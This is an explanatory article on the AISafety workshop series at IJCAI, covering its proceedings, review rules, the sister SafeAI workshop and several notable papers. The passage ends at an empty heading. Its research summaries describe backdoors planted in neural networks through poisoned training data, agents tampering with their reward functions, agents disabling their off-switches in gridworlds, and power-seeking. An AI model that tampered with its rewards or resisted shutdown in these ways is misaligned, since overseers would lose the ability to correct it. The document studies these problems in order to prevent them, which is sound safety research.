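# The AISafety workshop at IJCAI: its proceedings, notable papers and invited talks

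## What did the workshop publish, and how were the papers chosen?

AISafety was a yearly workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence, held from 2019 to 2024 as part of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the main general conferences in the field. CEUR-WS, a free online publisher of workshop papers, published each year's proceedings as a numbered volume. Such workshops are small meetings of a day or two with their own organisers, calls for papers and reviewers, so a paper at AISafety was not a paper at the main IJCAI conference.

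The organisers wanted to bring together people who usually publish separately. In their 2019 call for papers, they argued that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are inadequate for learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy. They also asked for work connecting the hazards of present-day systems with those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as versatile as a person. Their topics ranged from runtime monitoring, safety standards and certification to reward hacking (an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its success is measured) and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off). The list had hardly changed by 2024, when the call still included all of these topics and added a question about how to safeguard generative AI and large language models.

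### The six volumes

| Year | Where and when | CEUR-WS volume | Papers published | Submissions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Macao, 11–12 August | 2419 | 21 | | |
| 2020 | Online (planned for Yokohama), January 2021 | 2640 | 16 | | |
| 2021 | Online, 19–20 August | 2916 | 18 | | |
| 2022 | Vienna, 24–25 July | 3215 | | | |
| 2023 | Macao, 21–22 August, jointly with the Safe Reinforcement Learning workshop | 3505 | 9 | | |
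| 2024 | Jeju, South Korea, 4 August | 3856 | 8 | 11 | 72% |

The workshop's proceedings shrank from 21 papers in 2019 to 8 in 2024, partly because they no longer included posters. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019), a contents list from an online bibliography of computer science, divides the 21 papers into 13 from the ordinary sessions, 7 posters and one paper that accompanied an invited talk. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020) has 11 session papers and 5 posters, and dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* (2021) has 11 and 7. All nine papers in dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* (2023) belong to sessions, as do the eight from 2024. Leaving out 2022, the number of session papers fell much more gently than the total, from 13 to 11, 11, 9 and then 8.

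The table doesn't include the number of papers for 2022. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists six sessions, two of them for short presentations. No other year had as many sessions, but the session count is a poor guide to the workshop's size, since the 2023 edition spread its nine papers over five sessions.

The papers from the 2020 workshop went online about six months before anyone presented them. The AISafety call had announced a meeting in Yokohama on 11 and 12 July 2020, but IJCAI postponed the whole conference because of the pandemic, and the workshop moved to January 2021. CEUR-WS still published Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* online on 16 July 2020. The volume's date is therefore the one to use when working out who published an idea first.

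In other years the gap was smaller, and the proceedings could appear before or after the workshop. Espinoza, Yu and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* appeared twelve days before the meeting, while Pedroza, Huang and colleagues' *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2024 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* appeared about four months after it. But even in 2024, the organisers wanted final manuscripts by June, well before the August workshop. So the published papers mostly show what authors thought before the discussion.

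A different worry about the 2023 count is that the joint volume mixes two workshops. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists editors from both. (Reinforcement learning, or RL, trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes.) But the two committees handled submissions separately, according to Safe RL's web page for the joint event, *AI Safety*, and authors on the Safe RL side could choose whether to publish with CEUR-WS. They had some reason not to, since the Safe RL call asked for papers of at most three pages and allowed work similar to papers under submission elsewhere, while CEUR-WS required original manuscripts and ruled out double submission. The volume's Safe RL session contains a single paper, by Ruoqi Zhang and Jens Sjölund, so the merger probably added very little to the total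 of nine.

No workshop called AISafety appears on the IJCAI lists for 2025 or 2026, and neither list gives a reason. The 2025 list skips seven numbers, possibly because workshops were withdrawn, so it shows what the conference scheduled but not necessarily everything people proposed. By 2026, the subject that AISafety had tried to cover in one workshop was spread over several more specialised ones. These included SAFER, on a roadmap for trustworthy AI agents; RobustifAI, on making generative systems reliable; a second workshop on the safety of AI-generated content; and a first workshop on "Safe Physical AI".

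### Review and selection

Two or three members of the programme committee reviewed each submission. Review was single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were but authors did not know who their reviewers were. Authors could also anonymise their manuscripts. These rules stayed the same from the first call for papers to the last.

Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that the 2024 workshop accepted 8 of 11 submissions, or 72%. The main IJCAI conference track accepted 681 of 4,537 papers, or 15%, in 2022 (IJCAI, 2022). The years and the kinds of paper differ, but the gap is wide enough to show that the workshop was much less competitive than the conference. The 72% may not be typical of the whole series, because one different decision would have changed it by nine percentage points, and the earlier editions,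 which had more papers, may have been more or less selective.

The 2024 volume was small mainly because few people submitted papers. The workshop received only 11 submissions, about half the number of papers it published in 2019, so strict reviewing explains little of the difference. A rule that presenters must attend in person may have put some authors off. The organisers introduced it in the 2023 AISafety call, saying that they could not guarantee streaming and that a hybrid meeting would take too much work.

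From 2020 the organisers invited papers that IJCAI had rejected, and authors could attach the conference's reviews. The 2019 call did not include this invitation. The rejected papers were not necessarily weak, since a conference that rejects 85% of its submissions rejects a lot of sound work. Any attached reviews also gave the workshop committee more information than its own two or three reviews alone. Some of the workshop's papers were probably first written for a larger venue, though, and their authors had good reason to try one again.

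The workshop also accepted position papers, which argue for a view or a research direction and need not report a result. In 2019, position papers could be two to four pages long and full technical papers six or seven. By 2024, the limits had risen to five to seven pages for position papers and seven to nine for technical papers, with references now included. The contents lists do not separate the two kinds, so a total such as "18 papers" can include both.

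Speakers could also propose a technical talk by submitting a one-page abstract. The 2022 AISafety call specified that these talks had no associated paper. In 2023 and 2024, authors could keep accepted papers out of the proceedings. The organisers explained that CEUR-WS is "archival", meaning that nobody can remove a paper once it is there. Some conferences and journals refuse work that has already appeared in archival proceedings, which matters to authors hoping to publish in a more prestigious venue. If the most ambitious authors used the option, the later volumes would understate what people heard at the workshop, but it is unclear how many did.

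### What happened in a session

The organisers designed the sessions around debate. For the first day in 2019, they planned short pitches followed by a joint panel to discuss the individual papers and the questions they shared. They gave the second day to the "AI Safety Landscape", a separate programme of invited pitches and structured panels.

In the mature format, described in the 2024 preface, each session had a chair, who kept time and moderated; presenters, who had ten minutes each; and discussants, who critically reviewed the session's papers before a general debate. At the sister workshop SafeAI, which used the same format, discussants were typically members of the programme committee or presenters from other sessions, according to its 2021 page. The page also includes a warning to speakers that longer and more detailed talks may alienate part of an interdisciplinary audience.

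Each paper received two or three written reviews and then a public critique from someone who had read it carefully, which is more attention than a poster at a big conference often gets. Presentations were still short. In 2024 the eight papers shared 80 minutes, while two 45-minute keynotes and a 25-minute invited talk took 115. Invited speakers usually didn't publish a paper, so the proceedings omit more than half of that year's scheduled speaking time, not counting debates. The 2019 volume is an exception. It includes that year's invited talk as a paper by John McDermid of the University of York, with Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli as co-authors.

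### A sister workshop with nearly the same name

SafeAI, which is easily confused with AISafety, was a workshop at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which meets in the winter. *The AAAI-19 workshop on artificial intelligence safety (SafeAI 2019)* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first edition, held in Honolulu in January 2019, six months before the first AISafety volume appeared. Four of that edition's five organisers also edited the AISafety volume.

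By 2022 the AISafety and SafeAI proceedings were hard to tell apart. The SafeAI volume, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022), has the same main title as the AISafety volume, and the full titles differ only in the short name in parentheses. All eight editors of AISafety 2022 were also among the nine editors of SafeAI 2022. The volumes can be safely identified by number, since SafeAI is 3087 and AISafety is 3215.

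The confusion matters because SafeAI published some well-known work, such as *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM Research. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, so that a network behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. The method groups training examples that share a label by the activity they produce inside the network, and the tampered examples tend to form their own cluster. The paper won the best paper award among 22 at the Honolulu meeting, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, a co-organiser. It was published in volume 2301, as part of SafeAI's record rather than AISafety's. Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, also gave his Honolulu talk at SafeAI rather than AISafety.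 He spoke on adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand inputs that someone has altered to fool it.

### How to judge whether a paper mattered

Uptake is how a paper was used after publication. Its authors may have published an extended version or built further work on it, and other researchers may have made substantive use of it by running its method, adopting its definition, testing its claim or arguing against it at some length. A mention in a list of background references counts for little.

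Citation totals are a poor way to choose notable papers from this workshop. Many of the papers were already on arXiv, the server where researchers post manuscripts before or without formal publication, or came out later in a journal or at a larger conference. A researcher who cited the preprint may never have heard of AISafety. If a citation index merges the versions of a paper, the workshop entry's total includes every citation of the preprint or journal article. If the index lists them separately, the workshop version can appear to have few citations even when the work was widely read. Titles also change between versions, which makes separate listings more likely.

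In the 2023 and 2024 calls, the organisers told authors that CEUR-WS is "similar to Arxiv". From 2020 to 2022, they announced plans for a special issue of a journal after the workshop, as in the 2021 AISafety call. They offered a place to discuss work and put it on record, in many cases before it was published elsewhere.

Extended versions of a paper and the work of people who used its idea usually make it easy to find out whether the idea was developed or used later. It is much harder to show that the workshop itself contributed. That would take something like an author thanking the workshop's reviewers or discussants for a change to the argument, or later researchers relying on a result that appeared only in the CEUR-WS version. A paper could have a long citation record even if the workshop had made no difference.

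## Which alignment papers did later research take up?

Most of the alignment papers that later research clearly took up came from one 2019 session, which dblp lists as "Reinforcement Learning Safety". Three of its four papers belong to lines of research that continued for years. Two propose ways to keep an agent from causing side effects, and the third offers a way to diagram what an agent has reason to influence. All three had appeared as preprints before the August meeting, in June 2018, February 2019 and June 2019, so their later use is weak evidence that the workshop itself affected later research. Two papers from 2020 are also notable, one on how robots learn what people want and one on the theory of rational choice.

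### Penalising side effects

A reward function usually covers the task and leaves out the rest of the world. An agent that earns reward for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty for disruption:

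total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. The baseline b is the state used to measure the agent's effects, d is the size of the deviation from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages deviations without forbidding them, so an agent whose task is to make an omelette can still break eggs.

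Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, depends on which states the agent can still get to. Write R(x; y) = 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) Then

d(s′; b) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0)

In this simple version, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline and now cannot.

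In a small invented example, an agent starts in the top left square of a grid with two rows and three columns. Its goal is in the top right square, and between them is a vase that breaks if the agent walks into it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, so the direct route scores 48 and the four-step detour along the bottom row scores 46. Without a penalty, the agent takes the direct route and breaks the vase. There are 11 possible states: five with the vase intact, since the agent can't share its square, and six with it broken. An agent that stands still can reach all 11, assuming it can keep moving after it reaches the goal. Once it has stepped into the vase, it can reach only the six broken-vase states, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour leaves all 11 states reachable and so has no penalty, which makes it the better route when β is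 above 4.4.

Earlier methods typically checked whether the agent could return to its starting state. This test gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so after one irreversible action the agent has no incentive to avoid others.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by other people. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant in which the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. Comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never done anything avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 50 for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent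 is penalized at every later step for the vase being intact. It does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent took all the same actions except its latest. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, at the same step as it receives the reward. From the next step on, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it. Comparing only the current states would miss delayed effects, since a vase is still whole just after the agent puts it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare them at each later step.

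The researchers tested the combinations in gridworlds (small simulated grids) and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline, and its discounted version scored 0 in the vase world with the plain inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in both worlds and in a third, where the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner. But the researchers chose β separately for each penalty and world, using a performance score that the agent had no access to. The experiments therefore show that a good setting exists, but not how a designer could find it without that score.

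Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in the first version of their preprint. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), a rival paper in the same session, built on that version. When Krakovna and colleagues revised their preprint, they took the stepwise baseline from *Conservative Agency* and credited it as the source. This exchange took place through preprints, before the workshop.

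Turner and colleagues penalise changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals, an approach they call attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward of type i that the agent could expect if it took action a now and then did its best to collect that reward, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

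Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight λ has the same role as β, and dividing the penalty by the scale makes λ easier to interpret. In the paper's gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward, so the penalty before division equals the scale. After division and weighting, the penalty is λ, so a goal worth 1 yields a net reward of 1 − λ. The agent gains 0.33 by finishing at the default λ of 0.67, but it never finishes if λ is above 1.

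The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, even though a more capable agent could serve the right goal better. It covers gains because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

| Gridworld | What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
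| Options | Push a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disable its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Put a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table overstates the difference between the two ideas. Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability with the older inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, and they expected it to pass all five tests if it used their own design choices. The revised experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this, since both measures did well with the stepwise baseline. AUP's stronger advantage is practical, because it needs only a set of auxiliary goals, while exact relative reachability requires a calculation for every pair of states, which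 is infeasible outside toy worlds. Turner and colleagues generated their goals at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour in the crate world.

AUP had a weakness with delayed effects too. A simpler version, which learned without a model of the world, failed the off-switch test. In an example where the only auxiliary reward is for staying switched on, disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the next one. If disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future reward. That is 250 at the paper's setting of γ = 0.996. The full version passes the test because it looks several steps ahead, which requires a good model of the world.

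Both groups published follow-up papers in 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied AUP to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random auxiliary reward was enough to prevent many side effects. Krakovna and colleagues' *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rewarded the agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the AUP paper as a chapter. AUP is fairly directly related to power-seeking, since it penalises an agent for becoming better at pursuing auxiliary goals, and gaining resources or control usually makes an agent better at pursuing almost any of them.

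*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the most recent extension, addresses how to choose λ. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that use past errors to give guarantees about future ones. The guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so a designer can aim for an acceptable rate of harm without guessing a value for λ.

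Krakovna and colleagues point out that "doing nothing" can be a bad standard of comparison. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so an agent driving the car would not be penalised for spilling the coffee. A better default might be to follow the road, but that makes a penalty that was meant to be general depend on knowledge of the task. They also note that penalising every change, as AUP does, makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

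### Drawing what an agent has reason to influence

The session's other influential paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), redraws about a dozen proposals and variants in one notation to help compare whole designs for safe AI. A causal influence diagram has three types of node: circles for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise. A solid arrow means one thing causally affects another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

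In the basic diagram, for ordinary reinforcement learning, the world begins in state S₁. A dotted arrow leads from S₁ to the square A₁, because the agent observes the state before it picks an action. Solid arrows lead from S₁ and A₁ to the next state, S₂, which depends on both. Each state also has an arrow to its own diamond (R₁, R₂ and so on), which represents the reward the agent receives there. The pattern repeats at every time step. No arrow leads directly from an action to a reward, so the agent can raise its rewards only by changing the state.

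In a real machine, though, the reward function is physical, and the agent might be able to alter it. Adding a node for it to the diagram shows a second path from action to reward, which gives the agent a reason to tamper with how its success is measured. The diagram also shows a problem with systems that only make predictions. If people trust a system that predicts a company's collapse, the prediction may cause the collapse, and the system is then scored as fully accurate. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the prediction to the state of the world, and another runs from there to the reward. One proposed fix is to score the system only on what would have happened if nobody had read its prediction, which removes this path.

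Everitt, Carey and colleagues formalized this kind of reading in *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021), proving exact graphical tests for questions such as whether an agent could use a given variable as a means to its goal. For a single decision, this requires a path of arrows from the decision through that variable to the agent's utility. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites the workshop paper alongside later work on reward tampering, on causality in games and on robust agents. Much of that later work shares authors with the workshop paper and develops the same tools.

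Another researcher ran into trouble using the diagrams. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) includes a causal influence diagram of an agent with an added safety layer, but the same diagram fit the agent without the layer equally well, so it could not show what made the design safe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) takes up the 2019 programme of comparing proposals. It reports that indifference methods, which aim to make an agent indifferent to certain events such as being switched off, were much harder to draw than expected. The paper therefore uses two diagrams for some agents, which makes the role of the machine learning system more explicit. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated some limits of their diagrams, which assume a competent agent pursuing a goal and so offer little help with faulty reasoning or malicious inputs.

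### When a robot mistakes a person's options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies robots that learn what people want by watching what they choose. What a choice shows about a person's preferences depends on which alternatives they considered. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

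"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" sorts a robot's mistakes about a person's options into five classes, based on whether the best option was available to the person and how the person's real set of options overlaps with the set the robot assumes. It compares the classes in gridworlds by measuring regret, the reward that a robot loses compared with one that knew the person's real options. Median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did, but the means differed a lot. In the worst class, the best option was missing from the person's set, and each set contained options that the other lacked. Mean regret there was 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7, compared with a mean of 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus the missing best one. Regret was higher in the worst class because the person's choice can be the worst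 option in the robot's set. The robot then infers the opposite of the truth, for instance that someone who picked the least bad route through lava wants to walk through as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, but their own examples show that this can also cause errors. The robot misreads the peanut shopper because it assumes too many options. The same happens in an experiment where a simulated person considered only routes ending at a goal square, with a regret of 0.67. Assuming a large set replaces occasional disasters with more ordinary errors, which may well be preferable. However, the researchers drew most of their option sets at random, which they say is unrealistic, so the size of the benefit for real people is unclear.

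For this paper the workshop version came first. The preprint followed in January 2021, still with the workshop's name under its title.

### Taking money from causal decision theorists

A paper on the foundations of rational choice was among the 2020 posters, according to dblp. It criticizes causal decision theory (CDT), the view that people should judge an action only by what it would cause. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Under CDT, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) later represented this reasoning and its rivals with an extended version of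 causal diagrams.

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) tend to end up with less money in Newcomb's problem, but they can reply that the predictor had already left them less before they chose. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) set out to construct a case in which followers of CDT voluntarily lose money. In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

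The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. CDT recommends buying anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities, before choosing, that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. That box costs $1 but seems to be worth at least $1.50.

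A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who knows he will follow CDT expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that setting this up takes very little predictive skill. A seller who is right 55% of the time could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make about 5 cents per sale. People are also predictable in similar games. By October 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

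The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes that CDT recommends the purchase at all. In his blog post *More troublesome sequential choices*, he objects that the argument uses the beliefs the buyer had before thinking about what to do. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option must look best at the moment of choosing. As the buyer leans towards box 1, he gains evidence that it is empty, and box 2 starts to look better, so he can't settle on either and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision ends, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. This seems a good answer for buyers who are unpredictable when torn, but it is less convincing for a computer program whose code the seller has read. Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable in such a case, and says that buying nothing is intuitively still better than buying a box, but CDT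 would have to be extended to explain that intuition.

Another defence appeals to caution. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) discusses a similar offer, in which the safe option is an envelope with $40 and two boxes share $100. A sufficiently risk-averse follower of CDT can take the envelope. This defence doesn't carry over well to the Adversarial Offer. Someone who expects to buy nothing, and trusts the seller's 75% accuracy, must think that both boxes are probably full. If the seller's possible errors are split evenly between the boxes, each is full with probability 0.875. Solomon's sample rule for cautious agents squares that probability, giving about 0.77, and buying a box still looks about $1.30 better than buying nothing.

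The Monday version may prove less about CDT in particular. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Gerard Rothfus argues that every decision theory meeting two attractive conditions faces a similar charge of inconsistency over time. His argument doesn't apply to the one-step offer, which doesn't depend on choices at different times.

*The Philosophical Quarterly* published the journal version on 23 January 2021, the same month as the postponed workshop. PhilArchive listed four citations in March 2025, but it probably omits much of the computer science literature.

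Oesterheld and Conitzer have continued the work themselves. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether CDT does better if agents suspect that they are simulations inside the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that gives this a 50% chance should take one box, because that earns $499,500 more on average than taking both. They prove that suitable beliefs of this kind can make CDT agree with the best plan chosen in advance if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. If the predictor's behaviour jumps abruptly, some cases have no such solution.

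Neal (2026) uses the simulation idea to defend CDT in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Neal argues that present technology allows moderately accurate predictors, and that a person facing one should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, and CDT would then recommend taking one box. Neal also examines "Newcomb insurance", a variant with two decisions in sequence, and argues that setting it up would require fantastic technology of this kind. CDT may then struggle to settle on a choice, but Neal holds that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

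## Which safety-engineering papers did later research and practice take up?

Two of the workshop's engineering papers have clear follow-ups. One is about estimating how often a classifier will fail in use, and the other is about protecting neural networks from hardware faults. The original authors did most of the later work on both. The workshop also published an account of a planned aviation standard, but several hundred engineers were already working on that standard, so its progress is weak evidence of the paper's influence.

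### Safety arguments that change with the system

John McDermid's invited talk in 2019 was about the assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers traditionally write most of this argument before the system enters service, which suits autonomous systems less well because their behaviour and surroundings may change afterwards. In the accompanying paper, "Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems", McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed using machine learning to supply evidence for the safety case, so that engineers could update it as the system's behaviour changed.

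The safety case for a delivery robot might assume that people step into its path about once a day. If engineers train a model on the robot's logs and find that this happens ten times a day near schools, they can revise their hazard analysis and perhaps keep the robot off those streets. But the model may also be wrong, so it needs some assurance of its own.

The University of York has since published detailed guidance on the subject, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022), which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated in July 2026. McDermid and Habli co-wrote both versions. *The Safety of Autonomy*, a later overview of York's approach by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, argues that existing safety processes still work for autonomous systems but need extra methods, especially where machine learning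 handles perception and decisions. All three of the 2019 paper's authors contributed to this overview. The 2019 paper was therefore an early statement from a research programme that is still running. The guidance may not have grown out of that paper, however, since a large group at York was working on the same problem.

### Weighting errors by how often they would occur

A classifier's error rate on a test set is a good guide to its error rate in use only if the test set resembles what the classifier will meet. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, address this by dividing the possible inputs into small cells. They estimate the error rate within each cell and weight it by the operational profile, a description of how often real use produces each kind of input:

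λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, λᵢ is its error rate in cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. An invented example with a traffic-light classifier and only three cells shows the arithmetic:

| Cell | Share of use | Error rate in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
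| Dusk | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Low sun behind the light | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.38% |

A plain average of the three error rates would be 7%, which is far too pessimistic for this use. The table also shows that effort should go to low sun, which accounts for 1% of the inputs but more than half of the errors. If the operator moves the same classifier to a place where the input shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, λ rises to about 2.2%.

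Real cells are much smaller than "dusk", because every input in a cell must have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier findings that, in image datasets, pictures of different things always differ by some minimum distance. They estimate that distance from the closest pair of examples with different labels and make the cells slightly smaller. They then get the operational profile by fitting a smooth density to recorded inputs, which don't need labels. Finally, they draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.

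The correct label matters here because a classifier can be robust and still be useless. One that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust, since no small change to the picture alters its answer.

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge (points on a square) | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
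| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting has the largest effect on MNIST, cutting the estimate to about a third, so the network's weak spots are mostly in cells where inputs are rare. It raises the estimate for the Siemens data, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. None of these experiments compares an estimate with errors counted in real use, so they show that the calculation is feasible but not that it is accurate.

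The paper's confidence bounds also look doubtful. The method adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate to get an upper bound. For the Siemens data, Zhao and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004, which implies a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.9%, but they report a bound of 0.49%. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the bound is too low.

A more basic problem is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The Siemens points have two coordinates, so a grid of 250 by 250 gives 62,500 cells. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in two would give about 10²³⁶ cells. As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR10, divide that smaller space into cells, and test only the most visited ones. They tested 170,000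 cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR10 run would take about 43 hours on a single machine testing one cell at a time.

The compromise weakens the estimates. Zhao and colleagues suggest assuming an error rate of 100% for the untested cells. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, this adds one percentage point to the estimate, which is too coarse for a component that may fail only once in a million inputs. They also left out the variance for both image datasets, so those estimates have no confidence bounds.

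When a cell has no labelled example, the method takes the network's majority answer there as the correct label. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the method records no errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that treating the majority answer as correct is a strong assumption, and suggest paying people to label inputs from suspect regions.

The method was part of a wider plan to find a network's faults, fix them and then reassess it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had proposed the fault-finding part in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), two months before the workshop paper's preprint. They objected that testers waste effort on adversarial inputs that would almost never occur, and proposed looking for the likely ones. The group then used reliability estimates in assurance cases in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments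 for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, which appeared in December 2021. That paper cites the AISafety version by its CEUR-WS volume number, which is unusually direct evidence that the workshop version was in use, although the citation comes from the group that wrote it.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

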